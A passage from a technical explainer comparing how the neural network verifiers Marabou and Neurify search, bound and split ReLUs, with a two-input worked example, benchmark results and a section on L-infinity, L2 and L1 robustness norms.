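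DeepSoI gives up after a set number of rejections, two in most of those experiments, and Marabou then splits. In the example, DeepSoI might try all four patterns before reaching that limit and return UNSAT without splitting, but trying every pattern is infeasible with hundreds of unstable ReLUs. Given unlimited time, the sampling would find a counterexample if one exists, but there is no guarantee of how long that takes. In practice, proofs of UNSAT come from splitting.

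Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 queries about 11 networks that read handwritten digits, photographs, traffic signs or images of a taxiway. Each query had one processor thread and one hour. Marabou solved 463 queries when it relied only on splitting and solving the relaxed constraints, and 711 when DeepSoI was added with everything else unchanged. Both versions started from the same DeepPoly bounds, so most of the gain must come from DeepSoI. On one taxiway network the number solved rose from 2 to 70 out of 90, but on the smaller traffic sign network it fell from 90 to 89.

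### Splitting and backtracking

DeepSoI also helps Marabou choose which ReLU to split on. Whenever it switches a ReLU's term, it records how much the minimum changes and updates that ReLU's pseudo-impact, a running average of these changes that gives recent ones more weight. Marabou splits on the ReLU with the highest pseudo-impact. Little data is available near the top of the search tree, so the first few splits follow a fixed rule. In the 2022 tests, pseudo-impact raised the number of solved queries from 711 to 730.

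The example is symmetrical, so either ReLU will do. Suppose Marabou splits on the first. If it is inactive, z1 is 0 and y = z2, which is at most 2, so this side closes at once. If it is active, z1 = a1, but the triangle for the second ReLU still allows y to reach 3, at x1 = x2 = 1. This side needs another split. The finished tree has three leaves:

1. First ReLU inactive: y = z2 ≤ 2, so UNSAT.
2. First ReLU active, second inactive: y = z1 ≤ 2, so UNSAT.
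3. Both ReLUs active: y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so UNSAT.

Every leaf is UNSAT, so the whole query is UNSAT and y never exceeds 2.5. The table in the first section lists four cases, and the first leaf covers two of them at once.

When a leaf closes, Marabou returns to an earlier state and takes the other side of a split. Version 2.0 gives every state a level and stores the bounds and phases in data structures that return to their earlier values when the level drops.

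### Why the search is complete for ReLUs but not for sigmoids

Marabou can split on each ReLU only once along any path down the tree, so every path eventually reaches a state where all phases are fixed and linear programming gives a definite answer. The tree is therefore finite, though it may be enormous. The same argument applies to other functions made of a finite number of straight pieces, such as maximum and absolute value.

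Because a sigmoid is curved everywhere, straight lines leave a gap around it however finely you divide its range, so the solver can return values that don't lie on the curve. For sigmoid and the similar function tanh, Marabou has an extra mode called CEGAR (counterexample-guided abstraction refinement), which adds linear constraints to exclude those values and then solves again. This mode can prove properties and find counterexamples, but it may also keep refining forever.

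### Parallel modes and Gurobi

Marabou can divide a hard query among several processor cores. In its split-and-conquer mode, each core receives a sub-query and a time limit. If a core doesn't solve its sub-query in time, Marabou splits it again and gives each part a longer limit, as *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes.

Marabou can make the parts by cutting the range of an input or by fixing the phase of a ReLU. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020) explored both methods in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*. By default, Marabou cuts input ranges only if the network has ten inputs or fewer. This works well for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, because halving the range of one tightens bounds throughout the network, but halving the range of a single pixel in a 784-pixel image changes very little.

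When Marabou fixes phases instead, it looks for a ReLU that divides the work evenly between the two cases. One measure of this is polarity, (u + l)/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's sum. A value near 0 means the range extends about equally far on both sides of zero. In the example, both ReLUs' sums range from −2 to 2, so their polarity is 0.

In portfolio mode, every core works on the same full query with a different random seed. This helps only because DeepSoI is randomized, so one core may solve the query while another gets stuck.

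Users who have Gurobi can also use it for the search. Marabou then does the preprocessing and bounding, and encodes the query as a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU, such a variable can be 0 or 1 to select the phase. Neither approach is always better. In the 2022 tests, a mixed-integer encoding solved 77 queries on the smallest digit network, while DeepSoI with pseudo-impact solved 70. But on one of the taxiway networks, the mixed-integer encoding solved 40 and DeepSoI solved 71.

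### Learning from failed branches

The search described so far does not record why a branch failed. Reluplex already made some use of this information. If it had made eight nested splits and found a contradiction that came from the fifth, it could undo the last three at once. Modern SAT solvers go further by recording the combination of choices that caused the failure as a new constraint, called a clause, so that they never try that combination again. Marabou's developers were still working on this when they released version 2.0.

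*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds clause learning to Marabou. It records only the splits that led to a branch's failure, because a long clause listing every split on the branch would rarely apply anywhere else. When the linear constraints contradict each other, the solver can produce multipliers that combine the equations into one that no values within the bounds can satisfy. PICID checks which bounds this combined equation relies on. If a bound came from a split, that split goes into the clause. If PICID derived the bound from others, it traces those back in the same way.

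In the second leaf of the example, the first ReLU is active and the second is inactive. The contradiction uses only the equation y = z1 + z2 and the bounds z1 ≤ 2, z2 ≤ 0 and y ≥ 2.5. Of these, only z2 ≤ 0 comes from a split. PICID can therefore learn a clause that requires the second ReLU to be active, whether or not the first one is. In a bigger tree, this clause would close every other branch where the second ReLU is inactive, without any further arithmetic.

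PICID passes the clauses to CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, which handles the case analysis while Marabou does the arithmetic. Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou's existing proof-producing mode on networks with between 64 and 1,024 ReLUs. Each query had a time limit of 30 or 90 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark (queries) | Answer | Marabou with proofs | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
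|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | UNSAT | 82 | 95 | 110 |
| | SAT | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| CERSYVE, controllers (20) | UNSAT | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| | SAT | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SafeNLP, text classifiers (1,080) | UNSAT | 202 | 246 | 263 |
| | SAT | 578 | 620 | 632 |
| MNIST, digits (540) | UNSAT | 165 | 209 | 215 |
| | SAT | 36 | 25 | 54 |

On a single core, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times faster for UNSAT queries. For SAT queries, the results ranged from 2.9 times faster to about 1.5 times slower. This difference is expected because clauses remove regions that contain no counterexample but don't show where one is.

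These gains don't carry over directly to Marabou's default settings. PICID has to justify each step with a detailed proof, so it leaves out symbolic bounding methods such as DeepPoly, whose proofs are more complicated. NeuralSAT, a rival verifier that uses such methods, proved 135 of the ACAS Xu properties.

### Reusing conflicts across queries

Many tasks involve a long series of similar queries. For example, to find the largest ε for which a network is robust around an image, a program repeatedly tries a larger or smaller value depending on the previous answer. Marabou normally starts each of these queries from scratch.

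*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the failed phase combinations from one query in later ones. This is sound if the new query refines the old one, meaning that both concern the same network and the new query's allowed inputs and forbidden outputs all lie within those of the old query. A combination that is impossible under the looser constraints is also impossible under the stricter ones. In the example, y ≥ 2.5 rules out an inactive first ReLU. This remains true for y ≥ 3 or for a smaller input square, but not for y ≥ 1.5, because y can come close to 2 with the first ReLU inactive.

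At each state of the search, a SAT solver compares the ReLU phases fixed so far with the stored conflicts. This may let it close the branch or work out the phase of another ReLU. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this method in Marabou on three tasks.

The first was the search for the largest safe ε, for 1,000 digit images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185. A query can inherit conflicts only from queries with a larger ε. In this search, those are the queries where Marabou found a counterexample or failed to finish, so later queries can't use conflicts from proofs of robustness at smaller values.

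Input splitting benefited more, with the average time falling from 84 to 44 seconds. The queries came from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, and 491 of them were hard enough to need splitting. Each part of a split query is a refinement of the whole query, so Marabou can reuse everything it learned before the split.

The third task was to find a small set of pixels that is enough to guarantee a traffic sign classifier's decision. Only 70 of the 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those images, reusing conflicts reduced the average set only slightly, from 848.5 pixels to 844.2, but it helped Marabou reach small sets sooner.

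### Looking ahead before a split

A poor choice of split near the top of the tree is costly, because Marabou may have to repeat much of the same work on both sides. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, therefore try out several splits before committing to one. In Marabou, their method selects ten ReLUs whose phase looks most undecided. For each, it simulates a split and then a further split on either side, and counts how many other ReLUs this settles. If one side settles p ReLUs and the other q, the score is

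p·q/(p + q + 1).

This scoring favours even splits. A split that settles five on each side scores about 2.3, while a split that settles nine on one side and one on the other scores about 0.8. Marabou uses this score for the top five levels of the tree and then returns to a rule that needs less computation.

The simulations take time, so they reduce the total solving time only on hard queries. One easy query went from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, while a hard one went from 538 to 66. With a limit of 30 minutes, adding lookahead to a standard rule called BaBSR raised the number of solved queries about neuron activation patterns from 30 to 47 out of 235. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, adding it to pseudo-impact raised the number from 82 to 94 out of 120, but adding it to BaBSR made no difference (80 both times). On four networks that recognize digits, the change ranged from 3 fewer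 solved queries to 11 more, out of 500 each.

Much of the increase from 30 to 47 solved queries depends on using a depth setting of 5. When Davis and colleagues changed the setting to 4, 6 or 8, Marabou solved 36 of these queries each time, which is still more than 30.

Simulated splits can also reveal facts that hold for the whole query. Davis and Wu (2026) use them mainly for this purpose in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*. Before the search starts, they fix each unstable ReLU first to one phase and then to the other, and check each case with one DeepPoly pass and at most 400 simplex pivots. If a phase leads to a contradiction, the ReLU must be in the other phase throughout the query. If a phase forces the phase of a second ReLU, they record an implication, such as "if ReLU 3 is active, ReLU 8 is inactive".

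In the two-input example, this check rules out the inactive phase of each ReLU. Both ReLUs must then be active, so y equals 2·x1 and Marabou can return UNSAT without splitting.

On larger networks, a SAT solver combines these facts during the search and closes branches that contradict them. Davis and Wu also use these facts to shorten the clauses that PICID learns. If one phase in a clause follows from the others, they can delete it so that the clause applies to more branches. When the search finds new phases that hold for the whole query, Marabou repeats the checks, since some may give a stronger result.

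They compared this with the current version of Marabou, which includes PICID, using four cores and a limit of 20 minutes per query:

| Benchmark | UNSAT before | UNSAT after | SAT before | SAT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

The increase is largest on MNIST, at 34%. The checks took up 19% of the running time there, compared with 2.6% on ACAS Xu and less than 0.1% on SafeNLP.

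With the lemmas, Marabou found 21 fewer counterexamples on SafeNLP. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because the lemmas change the order in which Marabou explores the branches and it may reach the one with a counterexample later. Closing branches early helps more with proofs, since Marabou must close every branch to prove a property but needs only one to find a counterexample. An adversarial attack often finds counterexamples faster than searching branches does. Davis and Wu also added their method to α,β-CROWN, which runs such an attack first. The attack found every counterexample that α,β-CROWN reported, so the lemmas helped only with proofs, adding between one and four on each of four benchmarks.

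## How Neurify bounds and refines a network's output

Unlike Marabou, which searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints, Neurify starts by computing bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed input. If even the worst value within those bounds satisfies the property, Neurify has proved it. If not, Neurify splits the query into cases and computes tighter bounds for each. Researchers call this method branch and bound. Tighter bounds mean fewer cases, so most of the work on Neurify went into tightening them.

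### Interval arithmetic

The simplest way to get such limits is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in a calculation with a range. Adding two ranges means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. A positive weight multiplies both ends of a range, and a negative weight also swaps them. A ReLU replaces any negative end with 0. One pass through the network gives a range for each output and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the network on a single input.

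This range contains every value the output can take, so a proof based on it is sound. But it is often much too wide. For the two-input network, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 4, the limit from the first section, which is too loose to decide whether the requirement y ≤ 2.5 holds.

This limit is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two sums as independent even though they depend on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem. In the ReluVal paper, Wang and colleagues illustrate it with 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. The true range is 0 to 1, but interval arithmetic subtracts the range of x (0 to 1) from the range of 2x (0 to 2) and gets −1 to 2.

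### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, reduces this error by storing each unit's lower and upper bounds as equations in terms of the network's inputs, rather than as numbers. It converts the equations to numbers only when it needs to know how small or large their values can be.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this on a toy steering network. Its inputs are a distance d between 4 and 6 and an approach angle t between 1 and 5. The two hidden sums are 2d + 3t and d + t, and the output is the first ReLU's output minus the second's. The output should be at most 20. Interval arithmetic gives 11 to 27 for the first sum and 5 to 11 for the second, which only bounds the output between 0 and 22. But both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the output is d + 2t. This ranges from 6 to 16, so the output never exceeds 20.

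Unstable ReLUs are difficult to handle because no single linear equation describes their output. If a ReLU's sum ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), ReluVal discards the equations and passes on only the range 0 to u, a step Wang and colleagues call concretization. In deeper layers, sometimes only the lower equation can be negative, and ReluVal then keeps the upper one.

In the two-input network both ReLUs are unstable, so ReluVal concretizes both and gets y ≤ 4, no better than interval arithmetic.

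### Bisecting the inputs

When the limits are too loose, ReluVal cuts an input range in half and computes limits for each half. This reduces the dependency error because quantities vary less within each half. In the steering example, cutting the angle range at 3 improves even plain interval arithmetic, which then gives an output of 2 to 16 for the smaller angles and 6 to 20 for the larger ones. These limits are just tight enough to prove the requirement without any equations.

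ReluVal also runs the network on the midpoint of each piece. If the midpoint violates the property, it is a counterexample and the search can stop. Otherwise ReluVal keeps bisecting until it has proved every piece or reached a preset limit.

Repeatedly bisecting the input ranges can make the output bounds as accurate as required. Suppose every input range has width w, and L is a constant that limits how fast the computed output range can grow as the input ranges widen. Cutting every input range into N equal parts then overestimates the output range by at most 2Lw/N.

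If we cut the ranges of x1 and x2 alternately, we need to split the two-input network's input region into seven pieces. The half with x1 ≤ 0 needs no more cuts, since neither sum can exceed 1 there and y is at most 2. The other half takes five more cuts. The highest upper bound on y among the seven pieces is exactly 2.5, on the square where x1 and x2 both lie between 0.5 and 1.

ReluVal chooses which input range to bisect by estimating each input's influence on the output. It works backwards through the network to find a range for the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with an input. An active ReLU leaves the gradient unchanged, and an inactive one sets it to zero. An unstable ReLU could do either, so ReluVal multiplies the gradient by the range 0 to 1. It then multiplies the largest possible gradient for each input by the width of that input's range and bisects the range with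 the highest result.

The gradient can also make bisection unnecessary. If the gradient with respect to an input can't change sign, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases, so ReluVal needs to check only the two ends of the input's range. In the two-input network, the gradient with respect to x1 lies between 0 and 2, so y is largest at x1 = 1. There the sums are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2, neither of which can be negative, so y is exactly 2, which proves the requirement.

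Wang and colleagues measured how much each technique helped. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the bisection tree by up to 49% and the running time by up to 99.99%. Time fell much more than depth because each extra level can double the number of pieces. Choosing inputs by influence reduced the average depth by about 11% and the time by up to 96%. The check for a constant sign hardly changed the depth but reduced the time by about 17%.

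Bisection can also show where a network fails. For one ACAS Xu property in which only the distance to the other aircraft varied, ReluVal examined about 262,000 pieces of the input range. It proved the network safe from 400 to about 6,402 feet and located the violations between that distance and 10,000 feet.

But splitting input ranges is practical only when a network has few inputs. Cutting each of d ranges into N parts produces N^d pieces. Halving every range once gives 32 pieces for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but 2^784 for a small digit image with 784 pixels. Wang and colleagues report in the Neurify paper that ReluVal always timed out on their digit networks once each pixel could change by 5 or more.

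Neurify replaces the two parts of ReluVal that cause problems. It uses symbolic linear relaxation instead of concretization, and directed constraint refinement to split on ReLUs instead of inputs.

### Symbolic linear relaxation

For an unstable ReLU whose sum a ranges from l to u, Neurify keeps two linear equations:

- lower line: u/(u − l) · a
- upper line: u/(u − l) · (a − l)

For any input a between l and u, the ReLU's output lies between two lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at a = l to u at a = u. The lower line has the same slope and passes through the graph's corner at a = 0.

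Both lines have a largest error of −ul/(u − l). The upper line is this far above the ReLU at a = 0, and the lower line is this far below it at a = l and a = u. Concretization allows an error of up to u, which is always larger. For the ReLUs in the two-input network, where l = −2 and u = 2, the largest error is 1 with relaxation and 2 with concretization.

No other pair of straight lines has a smaller maximum error. An upper line must be on or above the ReLU at both ends of the interval, so it must also be on or above the line joining the ReLU's two endpoints, which is −ul/(u − l) above the ReLU at a = 0.

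For the lower line, let m1 be its error at a = l and m2 its error at a = u. It therefore passes through −m1 at one end and u − m2 at the other. The line can't be above 0 at a = 0, because the ReLU's output there is 0. Working out its height at that point turns this condition into

(u·m1 − l·m2)/(u − l) ≥ −ul/(u − l).

The left side is a weighted average of m1 and m2, since −l is positive and the weights add up to 1. At least one of the errors must therefore be −ul/(u − l) or more. Neurify's line makes both errors equal to this value.

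The smaller error is only part of the benefit. The lines also preserve some of the dependence on the inputs, so that terms can cancel later. In the two-input network, the upper lines are a1/2 + 1 and a2/2 + 1. Adding them gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which they couldn't do in ReluVal because it had replaced both equations with numbers. The limit falls from 4 to 3, which is still above the 2.5 needed.

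### Relaxation in deeper layers

Before the first unstable ReLU, the lower and upper equations of each sum are identical and exact. After it they usually differ, so in deeper layers Neurify can only bound a sum between a lower equation E_low and an upper equation E_up. Over the allowed inputs, E_low ranges from l_low to u_low, and E_up ranges from l_up to u_up.

A ReLU never decreases when its sum increases. Its output is therefore at least ReLU(E_low) and at most ReLU(E_up), and one can relax these two expressions separately. If E_low can never be positive, ReLU(E_low) is 0. If E_up can never be negative, ReLU(E_up) is E_up itself. Relaxation is necessary only for an equation that can take both signs. For an unstable ReLU, this gives four cases:

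| Largest value of E_low | Smallest value of E_up | New lower equation | New upper equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u_low ≤ 0 | l_up < 0 | 0 | u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (E_up − l_up) |
| u_low ≤ 0 | l_up ≥ 0 | 0 | E_up |
| u_low > 0 | l_up < 0 | u_low/(u_low − l_low) · E_low | u_up/(u_up − l_up) · (E_up − l_up) |
| u_low > 0 | l_up ≥ 0 | u_low/(u_low − l_low) · E_low | E_up |

The appendix to the Neurify paper gives the same conditions for two of these cases, apparently by mistake, but the signs of u_low and l_up determine which formula applies.

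Adding a second hidden layer to the two-input network shows the benefit of treating the equations separately. Suppose one of its units has the sum a3 = ReLU(a1) − ReLU(a2). Subtracting the pair of lines for ReLU(a2) from the pair for ReLU(a1) gives x2 − 1 ≤ a3 ≤ x2 + 1. The lower equation ranges from −2 to 0 and the upper one from 0 to 2, so the second row of the table applies. The ReLU's output therefore lies between 0 and x2 + 1, with no further relaxation.

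A simpler method would use one range for a3, from −2 to 2, and scale both equations by the same slope of 1/2. The upper equation would then be x2/2 + 1.5. At x2 = −1, this allows an output of 1, whereas treating the equations separately gives the correct value, 0.

Brix and Noll (2020), who partly rewrote Neurify as *Debona*, report that Neurify's code uses this simpler method. It keeps the two equations of every unit parallel, so they differ only by a constant. The bounds are still valid but looser than those the four cases allow.

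Parallel equations let Neurify merge everything known about a unit as it moves forward through the network, with computation that grows in proportion to the number of layers. Debona's equations can have different slopes, so it has to trace each unit back to the inputs to let terms cancel, and the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

### The lower line in Neurify and DeepPoly

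Neurify could reasonably use other lower lines, because any line through the corner of the ReLU with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the function. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes the lower line as free to rotate between these two slopes.

DeepPoly, the method behind Marabou's default bounds, uses the same upper line as Neurify but always picks one of the two extreme slopes, 0 or 1, for the lower line. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) sets the lower line to 0 if u ≤ −l and to a otherwise, because this gives the smaller area between the two lines.

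Take a ReLU whose sum ranges from −3 to 1:

| | Lower line | Largest error of the lower line | Area between the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | a/4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| DeepPoly | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Neurify's relaxation of a ReLU minimises the worst error, while DeepPoly's minimises the area between the upper and lower lines. For a ReLU whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Neurify's area is −ul, which equals DeepPoly's when u = −l and is larger otherwise. Neurify's lower line also allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces.

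The choice of lower line doesn't affect the upper limit in the two-input network, because both output weights are positive and only the upper lines matter. Singh and colleagues use the same two ReLUs in the first hidden layer of their main example and also find that the ReLUs' outputs sum to at most 3. But DeepPoly gives the exact lower limit, y ≥ 0, while Neurify's lines give y ≥ x1, and x1 can be as low as −1. In a deeper network, a looser lower line could also loosen upper limits, because a negative weight in a later layer makes one unit's lower line part of another's upper line.

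The slope that gives the best final bound depends on the later layers, so neither rule is best on every network. Brix and Noll tested this by giving Debona separate equations and a rule equivalent to DeepPoly's, then comparing it with a version that had the same faster code but Neurify's original bounds. They used 1,000 images of digits for each of seven networks.

The new bounds made the average output range 11% to 32% narrower. On a small convolutional network, the number of images proved robust rose from 674 to 865. On a network with two layers of 512 ReLUs, it rose from 17 to 59, but the number of counterexamples found fell from 252 to 224. Brix and Noll suggest that the new bounds change the order of the search, which can leave too little time to reach some counterexamples. The test changed the slope and separated the equations at the same time, so it doesn't show how much each change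 contributed.

### Directed constraint refinement

If the relaxed bounds don't prove the property, Neurify refines them by splitting on unstable ReLUs. It first asks a linear solver whether any allowed input violates the property according to the relaxed equations. If there is none, the property holds. If the solver finds one, Neurify proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the real network on the solver's candidate. If the candidate violates the property, Neurify returns it as a counterexample.
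2. If the candidate is spurious, Neurify ranks the unstable ReLUs by the gradient of the output with respect to each ReLU's sum, using ReluVal's backward calculation. A large gradient means that an error at this ReLU can have a large effect on the output.
3. It splits on the highest-ranked ReLU, with a ≤ 0 in one case and a > 0 in the other. The ReLU is now linear in each case and no longer needs relaxation.
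4. It recomputes the equations for each case and calls the linear solver again, with the split as an extra constraint.
5. A case with no solution is finished. For any other case, Neurify returns to step 1 and, if necessary, splits on another ReLU.

For a classifier, let T_low be the lower equation for the correct class's score and O_up the upper equation for a rival's. In the inactive case the solver looks for an input x that satisfies

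T_low − O_up < 0, a ≤ 0 and the limits on each input.

Neurify's linear programs are smaller than Marabou's because Neurify expresses the hidden units in terms of the network's inputs, which leaves the inputs as the only variables. Marabou gives every hidden unit its own variables. Neurify can also add a limit on the total change to the input, which L1 and L2 norm balls require.

Wang and colleagues write the split with a single equation for a to keep the notation simple. In deeper layers, a lies between two equations, so the constraint must be weaker to stay sound. If a ≤ 0, its lower equation must be at most 0, and if a > 0, its upper equation must be greater than 0.

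Convolutional layers need no special treatment, because a convolution is a weighted sum that reuses the same weights across an image. Neurify can't handle max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several values. Brix and Noll derived linear bounds for max-pooling, but Debona settled only 154 of 1,000 queries on a small test network using those bounds.

The cases are independent, so Neurify can solve them in parallel. Some branches go much deeper than others, so Neurify periodically redistributes the waiting cases among processor threads to keep every thread busy.

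### The two-input network

Relaxation gave y ≤ x1 + 2, so the solver looks for an input with x1 + 2 > 2.5. It might return x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where the relaxed upper bound is 3. Running the network on this input gives y = 2, so the candidate is spurious. Any other candidate would be too, since y never exceeds 2.

Both ReLUs have an output weight of 1, and their gradients are equal. Suppose Neurify splits on the one with sum a1.

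If a1 ≤ 0, this ReLU outputs 0 and only the other one contributes to y. The other ReLU's upper line gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so no input in this case can violate the requirement.

If a1 > 0, the ReLU outputs exactly x1 + x2. Adding the other ReLU's upper line gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1.

This can still reach 3, at x1 = x2 = 1. The solver may return that input, but the real output there is 2, so this candidate is spurious too. Neurify then splits on the ReLU with sum a2. When a2 ≤ 0, y equals x1 + x2, and when a2 > 0, y equals 2·x1. Both are at most 2, which completes all the cases and lowers the limit on y to its true maximum.

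Neurify's search tree has the same three kinds of leaf as Marabou's, but the two programs handle a state they can't yet close differently. Neurify tests the candidate counterexample on the network and splits again if it is spurious, while Marabou's DeepSoI procedure first tries to reduce the ReLU violations to 0.

### Why splitting every unstable ReLU is exact

All of Neurify's error comes from unstable ReLUs, since a network is linear once every ReLU's phase is fixed. Splitting on all n unstable ReLUs creates up to 2^n cases, none of which needs a relaxation. In each case the lower and upper equations coincide, so the linear solver works with the network's true output, and any candidate it finds is a real counterexample. The cases together cover the whole input set, so the property holds if none of them has a solution.

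Neurify would therefore settle any query with linear constraints if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic. In practice, it has to finish long before it has split on every unstable ReLU, and it rounds each range outwards to guard against rounding errors.

### How much each technique helps

Wang and colleagues report that symbolic linear relaxation removes, on average, 59.64% more overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. They also measured the width of the output ranges for each of three fully connected digit-recognition networks, averaged over 100 images and five sizes of change, from 1 to 25 per pixel.

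| ReLUs in each of the two hidden layers | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 111.87 | 52.22 |
| 50 | 230.27 | 101.72 |
| 512 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 |

The widths fell by 51% to 56%. The 59.64% figure isn't directly comparable, because it has a different baseline and covers only the error, while the widths also include the output's true variation.

To test refinement, they ran Neurify on a convolutional digit network with and without it, using 100 images for each value of ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel:

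| ε | Timeouts, relaxation only | Timeouts with refinement | Proved robust with refinement | Counterexamples with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 98 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 | 93 | 2 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 | 86 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 9 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |

For ε up to 3, relaxation alone settles nearly every image. Refinement adds the most proofs at ε = 5, where timeouts fall from 58 to 12 and at least 44 of the 46 additional answers are proofs. At ε = 25 it settles 55 more images, all with counterexamples, because the bounds are too loose to prove anything but violations are common enough that the solver's candidates include some.

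On the three fully connected digit networks, with a limit of ten minutes per image, adding linear relaxation to ReluVal settled 15% more cases on average. Replacing ReluVal's input bisection with ReLU splits then settled up to 65% more. For images, splitting on ReLUs therefore seems to help more than the better bounds do, though the choice of which ReLU to split also depends on those bounds.

The solver's candidates can include violations that an adversarial attack misses. Wang and colleagues took 60 properties for which Neurify had found a counterexample and ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient-based method, from random starting points. The attack found violations for 43% of the properties with five starting points and for 47% with 20. Because the sample included only cases that Neurify had solved, the test doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds where Neurify fails.

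### How the two approaches have converged

Marabou's predecessor, Reluplex, relied mainly on searching for a satisfying assignment, while Neurify's predecessor, ReluVal, relied mainly on computing bounds. Marabou's first release, in 2019, began to combine the two approaches by borrowing ReluVal's symbolic bounds. ReluVal still generally did better on ACAS Xu queries with four processor cores, and Marabou's developers concluded that their tool needed more reasoning about whole layers.

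Marabou 2.0 added DeepPoly analysis, which Wu and colleagues point out can also serve as an incomplete verifier by itself. During Marabou's search, each new split tightens some bounds. The next DeepPoly pass uses them to fix the phases of more ReLUs, which leaves fewer unstable ReLUs for the linear solver to handle.

Neurify became more like Marabou when it stopped bisecting inputs as its general method and began to split on ReLUs and call a linear solver. Both programs now bound the network, use linear programming to look for a candidate counterexample, and split on a ReLU if the candidate turns out not to be real. Neurify chooses that ReLU using the output gradient, while Marabou's default rule uses information from the DeepSoI search. Isac lists polarity and BaBSR among the other rules Marabou users can select. Marabou also keeps a form of input bisection in its parallel mode, by default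 only for networks with few inputs.

Marabou's linear program keeps both lower edges of each unstable ReLU's triangle, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, while Neurify and DeepPoly keep only one lower line. Singh and colleagues explain why bound propagation can't easily keep both. Each substitution would have to consider either edge for every ReLU involved, so a sum with p positive weights could produce 2^p lower bounds. A linear solver avoids this by handling all the edges at once, which can give tighter bounds in deep networks. However, Marabou's linear program is much larger, with variables for every hidden unit, and Marabou may have to solve it many times during the search.

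## Which distance norms each tool can handle

A proof of local robustness covers every input within a distance ε of an original input x0, so the guarantee depends on which norm measures that distance. Marabou and Neurify both handle the L-infinity norm directly. Both can also handle L1, though Marabou needs extra variables and Neurify's published L1 results cover only ten images on one network. Neurify's developers describe a method for L2 but report no results, and Marabou's complete search can't represent the L2 constraint exactly.

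### Three ways to measure a change

Suppose a network has d inputs, and let δ_i be the change in input number i, so δ_i = x_i − x0_i. The three norms turn this list of changes into a single number:

- L-infinity: the largest |δ_i|
- L2: √(δ_1² + δ_2² + … + δ_d²), the ordinary straight-line distance
- L1: |δ_1| + |δ_2| + … + |δ_d|, the total change

If one input changes by 0.6 and another by 0.8, the change has size 0.8 in L-infinity, 1 in L2 and 1.4 in L1.

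With two inputs, the L-infinity ball of radius ε is a square of width 2ε centered on x0. The L2 ball is a disc of radius ε that touches the middle of each side of the square, and the L1 ball is a diamond with its four corners at those points. With more inputs, the square becomes a box, and at each corner of the diamond one input still differs from x0 by ε while the others are unchanged. For a 784-pixel image, the diamond has 1,568 corners and the box has 2^784.

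### What a proof in one norm covers in another

At equal radius, the diamond lies inside the round ball, which lies inside the box. The largest single change is at most the square root of the sum of squares, because its own square is one of the terms in that sum. That square root is at most the total change, because squaring the total gives the same squares plus products that are never negative.

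A proof of robustness in L-infinity at radius ε also proves robustness in L2 and L1 at ε, because the L-infinity ball contains the other two. A counterexample in the L1 ball is also in the L2 and L-infinity balls, but one near a corner of the L-infinity ball may lie outside both of the others.

The box covered by an L-infinity proof reaches a straight-line distance of ε√d from its centre, which is 28ε for a 784-pixel image, but only at its corners. The proof therefore doesn't cover the whole L2 ball of radius 28ε. For example, changing a single pixel by 2ε stays inside that ball but leaves the box.

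To go from L2 or L1 to a norm with a bigger ball, the radius has to shrink:

| Proof at radius ε in | Covers L-infinity up to | Covers L2 up to | Covers L1 up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε | ε | ε |
| L2 | ε/√d | ε | ε |
| L1 | ε/d | ε/√d | ε |

For an image with 784 pixels, a proof that covers every input within L2 distance ε guarantees the result only up to an L-infinity distance of ε/28, and a proof for L1 distance ε guarantees it only up to ε/784. So the values of ε in two papers can't be compared unless both use the same norm.

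The size gap between the balls also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs, the disc fills 79% of the square and the diamond fills half of it. With 784 inputs, the diamond fills 1/784! of the box, which is less than one part in 10^1930. An L-infinity proof at ε is much stronger than an L1 proof at the same ε, and usually much harder to get.

### What each norm models and misses

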